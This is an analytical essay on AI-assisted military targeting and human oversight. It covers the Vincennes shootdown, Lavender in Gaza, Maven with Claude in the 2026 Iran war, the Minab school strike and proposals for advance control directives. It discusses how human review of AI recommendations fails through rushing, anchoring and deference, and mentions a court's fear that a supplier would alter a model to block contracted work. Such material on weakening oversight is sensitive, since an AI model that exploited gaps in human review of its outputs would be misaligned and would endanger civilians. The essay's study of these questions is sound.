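The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar and other data to track aircraft and guide missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's official inquiry, which compared the data Aegis had recorded with the crew's memories. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a code of the kind civil aircraft use. Crew members had told their captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and one had reported a code associated with Iranian F-14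 fighters. Investigators thought this crew member had probably picked up the code from a different aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. They concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. Crew members expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct output, and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. That claim goes further than the inquiry did. Aegis had collected data that pointed to an airliner, but a person still had to put the data together, and military aircraft can transmit civil codes too. The large screens also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during a gun battle someone had to work this out by comparing successive altitude readings on a small display.

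Captain Rogers had reason to fear holding fire as well as shooting. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, which had not fired on it, and 37 sailors died. The inquiry judged Rogers's decision reasonable on the information he had. But the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he had concluded the aircraft was not a threat. The two captains had access to much of the same information, so the pressure on Rogers does not fully explain the mistake.

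A machine might have done better if someone had programmed it to hold fire against any climbing aircraft with a civil code, but one programmed to treat every unidentified aircraft from Bandar Abbas as an enemy would have fired. The case shows that accurate data does not protect civilians if a frightened crew misreads it, and that a person who makes the final decision can make things worse.

The navy was also investigating itself. In 1992 Newsweek reported that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, a fact missing from the published version of the inquiry. The admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time of the incident confirmed it. The ship's position bears more on who was to blame for the confrontation than on the account of what the screens showed.

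### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Aegis and the Soviet satellites reported what seemed to be happening at that moment. The systems Israel has used in Gaza since October 2023 reportedly search large stores of intelligence to suggest whom or what to attack. Gospel suggests buildings and other structures. Lavender ranks people and is the more controversial of the two.

Most of the public claims about Lavender go back to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for an article in +972 Magazine in April 2024. According to these officers:

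- Lavender at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants;
- a check of a sample found that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong;
- officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to make sure that the target was a man;
- in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

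The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was only a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that officers assessed proportionality separately for each strike.

Part of this disagreement may be about words, since a database that compares sources and gives each person a score could be what the officers called an AI system. But the military's claim that analysts examined each target properly cannot be true if the checks often took 20 seconds, as the officers said. The officers had direct knowledge but were anonymous, and each may have seen only part of the operation. The military has the records but has not published them.

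Later reporting put more emphasis on the limits that commanders set. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack of 7 October, but said its forces had followed the law. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders accepted.

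They do not explain what disproves the officers' account, and both descriptions could be true. Commanders can set a low threshold, and their staff can then rush through the names it produces. Either way, the threshold matters a great deal because it determines how doubtful the additional names are. Suppose a strict threshold produces 10,000 names, 2 per cent of them wrong, and a looser one adds 27,000 names, 13 per cent of them wrong. The error rate for the whole list would be about 10 per cent, which hides how much worse the added names are. The number of people wrongly listed would rise from 200 to about 3,700.

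Whoever chose the looser threshold would have made a judgement affecting thousands of people. If the claim about 20 seconds is true, the officers who approved individual names had little chance to correct that judgement.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff follow a target from detection to attack. Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report, Lyngaas cites several sources familiar with the operations who said that AI tools such as Claude sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The public accounts do not separate Claude's contribution from the rest of Maven's.

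Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff had previously used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. The most detailed account of the change is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, who said that preparing lists of proposed targets took staff hours in past conflicts and that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

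American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran US Central Command before the war, told an audience that the command had built a system able to handle more than 1,000 targets a day, with room for more. Radar Online's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026) quotes Hegseth at a 10 November news conference putting the total at more than 13,000.

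According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that one person makes every decision within those 24 hours. If 50 officers worked at the same time, each could spend 72 minutes on a target. Staff can also choose fixed targets, such as bases, long before a war. The figure therefore does not show how long each review took, though it is a good reason to ask.

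Officials have consistently said that people made the decisions. Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not the software.

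No public evidence contradicts these statements, but they describe who had the authority to approve a strike, not how much an officer knew about a target when she approved it.

### Twenty people against two thousand

A common claim about Maven is that the software let about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which needed more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim and attribute it to a 2024 study by Georgetown University researcher Emelia Probasco on how the corps adopted the system.

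The corps developed its use of Maven largely through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, so the claim compares a unit in training with a headquarters that fought a war two decades earlier. It was not a controlled trial, in which two teams would have worked on the same targets, one with the software and one without. In an exercise, the enemy jams radios or moves into schools only if the script includes it.

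It is also unclear whether the two numbers count the same people. Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff. If the 20 are only those at the screens, a fair comparison would have to add to them the engineers who maintain Maven and the analysts who supply its data. Kahn and colleagues also say that the software cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 is 100 times 20, the two claims may describe the same saving, first in people and then in time.

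The reduction in staff could be much smaller than claimed and still be very large. But the comparison is about how much targeting work a small team can do. It doesn't include either group's rate of mistaken targets or show whether the 20 people had time to question the targets they handled. Removing 1,980 people from the process would also remove some who might have noticed a mistake.

### The school in Minab

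On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports two missiles and more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an early legal analysis, reported three missiles and at least 165 dead.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the compound. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Anyone who looked at recent images had a good chance of recognising it as a school.

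American databases still listed the school as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the building as a military target when it passed the information to Centcom, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry and quoted in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays the newspaper's further finding that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This does not quite fit with the commercial images, which already showed the pitch eight years before the strike. The staff may have had older or poorer images than reported, or may not have recognised what they showed.

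One analyst did notice the changes to the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. More generally, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Another safeguard had largely gone. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports for ProPublica that the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022, after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Officials told Bloomberg that Centcom's own team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. Checking all 1,000 of the first day's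 targets for ten minutes each would have taken that one person about a week, working around the clock. The review was not compulsory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake.

### Did AI play a part?

When Lyngaas wrote in May, it was still unclear whether AI had contributed to the mistake. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry were telling Bloomberg that it had. They said the school's wrong classification went into Maven along with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Some Centcom staff had relied too much on the software and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this.

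Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting weaknesses in it, and two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, the company added a feature that checks the intelligence again and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests software could have helped prevent the mistake, but not that Maven failed at something it was built to do.

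If the officials are right, the staff made something close to an error of omission, except that they were waiting for a kind of alarm the machine did not have.

The evidence does not show that AI chose the school independently or that the strike would have been avoided without AI. People working by hand would have started with the same false database entry. In 1999, when targeting staff had no such software, an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases used to check the target did not show where the embassy was. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target then too, but the attack went ahead.

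Speed may still have mattered. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to finalise targets. Maven made it possible to prepare so many targets so quickly, but people chose to do so when they could have used the hours it saved to look at newer photographs.

The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this. It opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). According to the Associated Press (2026), an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

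In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court's, and the report is not binding.

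Officials say the Pentagon's own report has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, still listed the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

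The mistake at Minab was factual, since nobody has suggested that a commander knew the building was a school and chose to destroy it anyway. Because the report is missing, the public cannot tell whether the people who approved the target had a real chance to find out that it was a school. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an investigation would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output.

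### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US government broke with Anthropic the day before the war began, though it was about to use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use technology it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a private supplier should not dictate how it operates. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries.

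The military did not stop using Claude straight away. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the Washington Post reported in late March that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and still being used to support the bombing of Iran.

Courts have since ruled differently on two parallel designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, permanently blocked one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude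 and barring contractors from using it in Pentagon work, although other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review, as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would obviously have kept Claude out of the work that led to Minab, because a person approved the targets.

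### What records would show

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Villar makes a similar point about authorisation. A log that records only an officer's name and the time of approval does not resolve this concern, because a careful officer and a careless one would leave the same entry.

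An investigator would learn more from records of:

- which evidence the officer opened, and how old each item was;
- what else she asked for, and whether it arrived before the strike;
- how many other targets she handled that hour;
- why she approved this one, in words she wrote before anyone knew the result;
- who set the thresholds that put the target on her screen.

For Minab, the first item might resolve much of the case. If the officer opened only the old database entry, she had no real chance of recognising a school. But if she approved the strike after opening a recent photograph, the inquiry would have to ask what she thought the football pitch was.

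As in the experiments, analysts could learn little from the officer's approval rate alone. Independent analysts could check a random sample of her approvals against fresh evidence. If she had rejected nothing on the list and one in ten of the approvals were wrong, as the officers in Gaza reportedly found with Lavender, her review had not made the list more accurate.

That would test whether she checked the facts, but not whether she weighed anything. War on the Rocks describes a distinction in British targeting doctrine, where a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. An army's records could show whether anyone considered the second question. Suppose officers approved every strike expected to kill fewer than ten civilians, whether the target was a headquarters or a parked lorry. They would only have been applying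 a numerical limit. If they sometimes refused a lawful strike because it would achieve too little, and wrote down why, they were exercising judgement, although others might disagree with it.

Such records would have to include what was on the screen at the time, because people misremember. Fogarty's investigators could tell that the airliner had been climbing only because the Vincennes had recorded its own data. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm, and the main evidence of what he was thinking that night is his own account from years later.

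## Should human judgement be exercised in advance or at the moment of decision?

The officers who approved targets on the first day of the war with Iran worked from lists and a timetable that others had prepared. An army that wants to avoid another Minab could give such officers more time and better evidence. Or it could rely on them less and take more care over the limits, thresholds and weights that people set for a system weeks or years earlier.

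### The white van

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that judgement should be exercised early. He imagines a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van but offers little else. Any white van could be harmless or carry fighters or explosives. Soldiers have to go by weak signs, such as how the van moves, when it appears, how close it is to known threats and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area.

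The usual conclusion is that a person on the spot must decide. Santoro disagrees. In outline, he argues:

1. If the signs are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue distort.
2. If a situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, one soldier under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better.
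3. Soldiers and software can both miss a real threat or attack a harmless van. Nobody can eliminate both mistakes, so someone has to choose a balance between them.
4. Soldiers with seconds to decide cannot choose that balance consistently, so it should be settled beforehand in line with doctrine, law and political accountability.

Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in what it attacks, and step in if it was, but they would not second-guess individual decisions. Santoro thinks this fits the American directive on autonomous weapons, which does not say when people must exercise judgement. He would hold engineers and procurement officers responsible the way armies already hold soldiers responsible, by distinguishing honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

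Soldiers make mistakes when deciding whether to fire. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a US research organisation. In one case, they mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. The figure shows how much depends on fallible judgement at the moment of decision, though it does not show that a model would have done better.

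A fixed balance would also be the same for everyone. Without one, a driver's life could depend on which road he took. Soldiers at one checkpoint might fire on a van they thought 60 per cent likely to be hostile, while those at the next might wait until they were 95 per cent sure.

Armed forces already judge in advance when they have to. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the automation bias experiments, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armed forces have used automated weapons since the early 1980s. These weapons include the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. A pilot who fires a radar-seeking missile cannot supervise it after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school.

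Sometimes judgement has to be exercised in advance because there is no time for it at the moment of decision. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes human review as both a safeguard and a possible disadvantage, and takes its main example from cyber defence. It cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell from a year in about 2021 to less than a day in 2026. *Human vs. Machine*, another Cipher Brief opinion article, describes similar pressure in Ukraine, where there can be more targets than any operator can review.

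### What can a person add at the last moment?

Santoro argues only against relying on operators who are under extreme time pressure and have "no more information than the system itself possesses". His argument is convincing for those operators, but many soldiers have more time or information.

A soldier at a checkpoint may know that the baker's white van passes at six every morning and that the baker's son is driving it this week. Petrov likewise used knowledge that his satellites did not provide. Engineers could add the baker's timetable to a model, but only if somebody thought to tell them about it.

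Soldiers can also lower a barrier, shout a warning or follow the van instead of shooting it or letting it pass. Santoro may be right that a person would classify an unfamiliar van no better than a model would, but a person who notices that the situation is unfamiliar can use these options to gain time. Designers can program the same caution into a model if it can detect unfamiliar situations, but building a model that can do so is hard. People sometimes fail to notice them too, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

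Santoro's first step also has a problem with its data. To learn which vans are dangerous, a model needs examples of vans that someone later confirmed were dangerous or harmless. Soldiers can search a van they have stopped or hit, but they rarely learn what was in one that drove on. Most of the reliable examples will therefore be vans that already looked suspicious. Soldiers who learn from experience have the same problem, so it weakens the case for the model but is not a reason to prefer the soldier's judgement.

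A more serious objection is that the purpose of an operation can change after someone has fixed the balance. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, imagines a compound where intelligence has identified an enemy commander responsible for scores of deaths. A strike would be lawful, but it would almost certainly end the commander's talks with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire. The channel for those talks took months to build. The compound is also close to an important cultural site. Then the commander prepares to leave for an unknown destination.

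A threshold that weighs wrongful strikes against missed targets is no help here, because it is set on the assumption that hitting the right man is correct. In this case striking him may be a mistake, and greater certainty about his identity would not help settle the matter.

Santoro could reply that someone should have changed the settings when the talks began. That would work if the people who control the settings knew about the talks, but few people know about a secret channel. The officer at the trigger probably would not know either. The example therefore supports involving someone senior enough to know the war's current purpose, which a junior operator with an approval button may not know.

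Monitoring for systemic failure has limits too. If a system's error rate doubled from 5 to 10 per cent of its attacks, the operator would expect two mistakes in 20 attacks instead of one, and the extra mistake could easily be chance. The operator would probably need well over a hundred attacks to be reasonably confident that something had changed, and someone would have to find out whether each one was a mistake. Monitoring suits a ship's defences, which can be tested against thousands of simulated missiles. It would not have helped the children in Minab, because a single wrong database entry does not produce a pattern.

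A recent Russian attack illustrates human judgement exercised before launch. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* summarises a New York Times investigation into a drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July. Operators had programmed it to fly to a petrol station, where its software chose the exact object to attack, probably propane tanks. The drone exploded nearby before reaching them. The software's choice may therefore not have caused the deaths, and people had already chosen to send a bomb to a petrol station. But if a bus had pulled in during the flight, people would no longer have controlled the choice of target.

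### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost in August 2009. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a decision he made about twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

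Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He now thinks that AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he opposes letting a machine make such a decision. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In close combat on the ground, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to work out which from the context.

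The story supports Santoro less than it first appears to. An exhausted man with elite soldiers, air support and good communications made a mistake that nobody at the point of decision caught, but a model given the same reports would probably have made it too. Because every input agreed, a tool for flagging contradictions could have helped only if it had drawn on information nobody was looking at, such as the positions of the other platoons. The reports may also have been less independent than they seemed, since men who have heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see enemies when something moves.

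His case for keeping the decision human therefore depends less on accuracy than on two other claims. One is that machines cannot interpret a scene like the child by the road, which could become less true as technology improves. The other is that responsibility is easier to trace when a person decides. Ramos could say at once who had decided and why, whereas under Santoro's scheme an inquiry might spend months tracing the mistake through designers, buyers and commanders. A prompt answer helps the families of the dead and an army that wants to learn, though it did not help the two wounded Rangers.

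The tool Ramos would have liked is a compromise, because it gives the officer better information but leaves the decision to him. Other writers have proposed more systematic ways to combine judgement made in advance with judgement made at the moment of decision.

### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, borrows an idea from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have been able to write advance care directives, which tell doctors what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that will act too fast, too slowly or too far away for a person to supervise. Preparing one would involve these steps:

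1. A commander works with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and specialists in simulation and decision-making.
2. They run the system through many simulated scenarios. They slow down a fast system, such as a cyber defence, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea surveillance craft, so that people can follow each decision.
3. They settle what the system may do, what it must not do and which conditions trigger each action.
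4. The commander signs a document recording the permitted missions, the terrain and weather it assumes, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what.
5. During the mission, the system compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, acts only within it and keeps a record.
6. Afterwards the team reviews the record and revises the directive.

In Devitt's scheme, a named commander approves limits for particular missions, whereas Santoro's leaves a general balance to the design. Devitt also says the commander must have all the relevant facts, because a commander who approves the limits knowing only some of them has not chosen freely enough to be responsible for the choice.

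Devitt herself raises the main objection, which is that much evidence shows medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to the few functions that people have planned for properly, and cannot change its mind about the agreement. But such a machine will also carry out the directive after the reason for it has gone. An army could reduce this risk by making each directive lapse after a few hours, or as soon as a superior changes the commander's intent. The second option would require a way to reach the system, which some of these missions lack.

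### Extended meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it means control that is more than a formality. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) extends this requirement to decision-support systems. Under the extended requirement, people must be able to check whether the system's perceptions are accurate, form a considered view of its recommendations, assess the likely effects of acting on them and filter out bad advice.

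They propose three ways to achieve this. Designers should slow the process down at high-stakes decisions and warn users when they are likely to rely on the machine too much. Commanders should define who is responsible for what at each stage, from design to use. Training should teach operators to be sceptical of the machine as well as how to operate it.

Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for a lack of time. In nuclear warning the shortage is inherent, because a missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. In Gaza, according to +972's anonymous sources, superiors created the shortage. One source said he and his colleagues were judged by how many targets they produced. A general can end this second kind of shortage by changing his orders.

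When the time to decide is inherently short, faster software may not help. Suppose a new system detects a launch three minutes sooner, but officers need five more minutes to check the warning because they cannot see how the system produced it. The president then has two fewer minutes to decide. Leaders could skip the check and keep the three minutes, but even a very accurate system may occasionally raise a false alarm, and a single one could start a nuclear war.

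### Agreeing which judgements stay human

Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must remain human, before the systems are fully in place. He accepts that the boundary could move as AI improves, faster for some judgements than for others. Meanwhile, he would use AI to scrutinise the targeting process, for example by having a second AI challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a commander sees it.

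An agreement of this kind would stop a government from accidentally handing over a judgement through a series of software updates, but it would be hard to write. The same target can be routine or momentous depending on facts outside the targeting system. The compound in Summers's example looks like an ordinary target to anyone who does not know about the ceasefire talks.

Elise Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, would let the form of human authority change during an operation. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026), it moves between approving each action, supervising with the power to intervene, and shaping the goals and thresholds, as the pace and the danger of escalation change. This is more flexible than a fixed list, but someone has to notice that the danger has changed and move the authority back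 soon enough. That person faces the same pressures as the operator Santoro worries about.

### What would help the person who decides?

All these proposals leave some decisions with people, who will make them badly if they are rushed, misled or afraid to object.

The simplest protection against rushing is a minimum time for each review. There is some evidence that time matters. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, cites a Wharton School study in which people followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds of following the wrong advice. The study tested ordinary users rather than officers, and it doesn't show that a compulsory wait would help, since a bored reviewer can let the time pass without considering the decision.

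Reviewing 1,000 targets for five minutes each takes about 83 hours of work, or a little over four hours for 20 reviewers. If an army imposes the rule without providing enough reviewers, the people it does have will find ways round it. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras of the US Army War College predict that overloaded people will bundle many decisions into one, defer to the machine or change its settings without permission. They conclude that human control may be unworkable in the fastest kinds of war, where each delay makes the next decision more out of date.

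Amoroso and colleagues point out that a reviewer with plenty of time can still be anchored by the machine's answer. One remedy is for reviewers to record their own view before they see it. The West Point cadets did this, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so it is unclear how much it helped. Recording a view first also means doing the work twice. A person cannot examine 50,000 images before the software does, so armies would have to reserve this remedy for the few targets that matter most.

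The system could also show a range instead of a single figure, which would give the commander a reason to look again. Devitt reports research showing that displayed uncertainty can delay decisions, because people dislike ambiguity, but that practice with uncertain information beforehand can speed them up. An army can therefore reduce some of the delay through training. But the display can also be wrong. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs.

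It would be safer still if the system gave no answer in conditions where nobody had tested it. The easier way to do this is to work from a list of conditions, so that a system tested on summer images from one region would not score winter images from another. Testing before purchase could supply the list. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, partly to find out where a system is likely to fail. It is harder to build a system that can detect when its own answers have become untrustworthy, and Devitt warns that this problem may be intractable. An enemy could also cause the system to stop giving answers by creating unusual conditions just before an attack, and the staff would then have to do the work by hand while under attack.

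Some officers will see a problem and keep quiet. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrules the system gets the blame if the decision goes wrong, whereas one who accepts bad advice can blame the AI. Those incentives would have to change for a right to refuse to work. Superiors could drop any quota for approvals, send a refused target to a second officer instead of back to the first, and investigate wrongful approvals as thoroughly as wrongful refusals. A second review might take only a few minutes. Some refusals will be mistaken, which is a more serious problem than the delay because soldiers who needed the strike may die.

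Training could help with most of these problems if it goes beyond general warnings about machines. Amoroso and colleagues mention research on "selective adherence", in which people accept a machine's advice when it confirms their stereotypes. An officer who already distrusts a village may be sceptical of the software only when it classifies a house there as harmless. Officers also need to practise deciding without AI support. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that such support can erode commanders' skill, as do Dorsey and Johnson. If so, moving judgement into design creates a problem later, because the officers who write next decade's rules will have made fewer decisions of their own.

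An audit cannot help the people killed by a mistaken strike, but it takes none of the commander's time. Summers cites the American review of the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what analysts had seen and assumed so that others could learn from it. He warns that an army cannot learn this way from a system if nobody can trace how it chose a target. Reviewers could at least rerun the system with one input changed, to see whether a recent photograph would have removed the target from the list.

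### The clinic under two designs

When the rules are set in advance, the commander meets her lawyer and engineers a week before the operation. They decide that the system may strike a suspected command post without her approval if no more than eight civilians are nearby and the probability that the target is a command post is at least 80 per cent.

The building beside the clinic then appears, with a probability of 85 per cent and between 2 and 12 civilians nearby. Whether the system strikes depends on details that sounded minor at the meeting. It strikes within seconds if the rule uses the midpoint of the civilian estimate, which is seven, but holds fire if the rule uses the upper figure of 12. If the analysts give the probability as a range from 60 to 95 per cent, the decision also depends on whether the rule uses the bottom of the range.

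This design is fast and consistent, and everyone knows who signed the rule. But nobody at the meeting mentioned ambulances, so the system does not account for the one now turning into the street. A strike that met both tests could also be unlawful because the drone had time to make another pass.

Under a point-of-decision design, she might use the ten minutes like this:

- In the first two minutes, she watches the footage and writes down what she thinks the building is.
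- She then sees the system's figure, with its range and a note that its training data came from another front.
- By the sixth minute, the drone has made another pass and a staff officer has telephoned the clinic.
- By the eighth, she has spoken to her lawyer and asked her superior whether the purpose of the operation has changed.
- In the last two, she strikes, waits or lets the target go, and records why.

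She may learn by telephone that the clinic is moving its patients out and that a short wait would spare them, or she may learn nothing while the enemy drives away. If she is exhausted, she may write down the answer she expects from the machine.

The second design also assumes that she has only one such building to consider. Forty of them at ten minutes each would take her six hours and forty minutes, by which time most of the targets would have moved. A rule written in advance could reduce the number she has to consider by clearing strikes on isolated positions in open country, ruling out those with too little evidence, and sending her anything near a clinic, a school or a place on a list that her superiors keep up to date.

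If that left ten buildings whose targets were all likely to move within ten minutes, she would need nine more equally prepared officers or have to let some targets go. Her superiors would have to decide before the operation how many such officers to provide and whether to slow the attack if there were too few.
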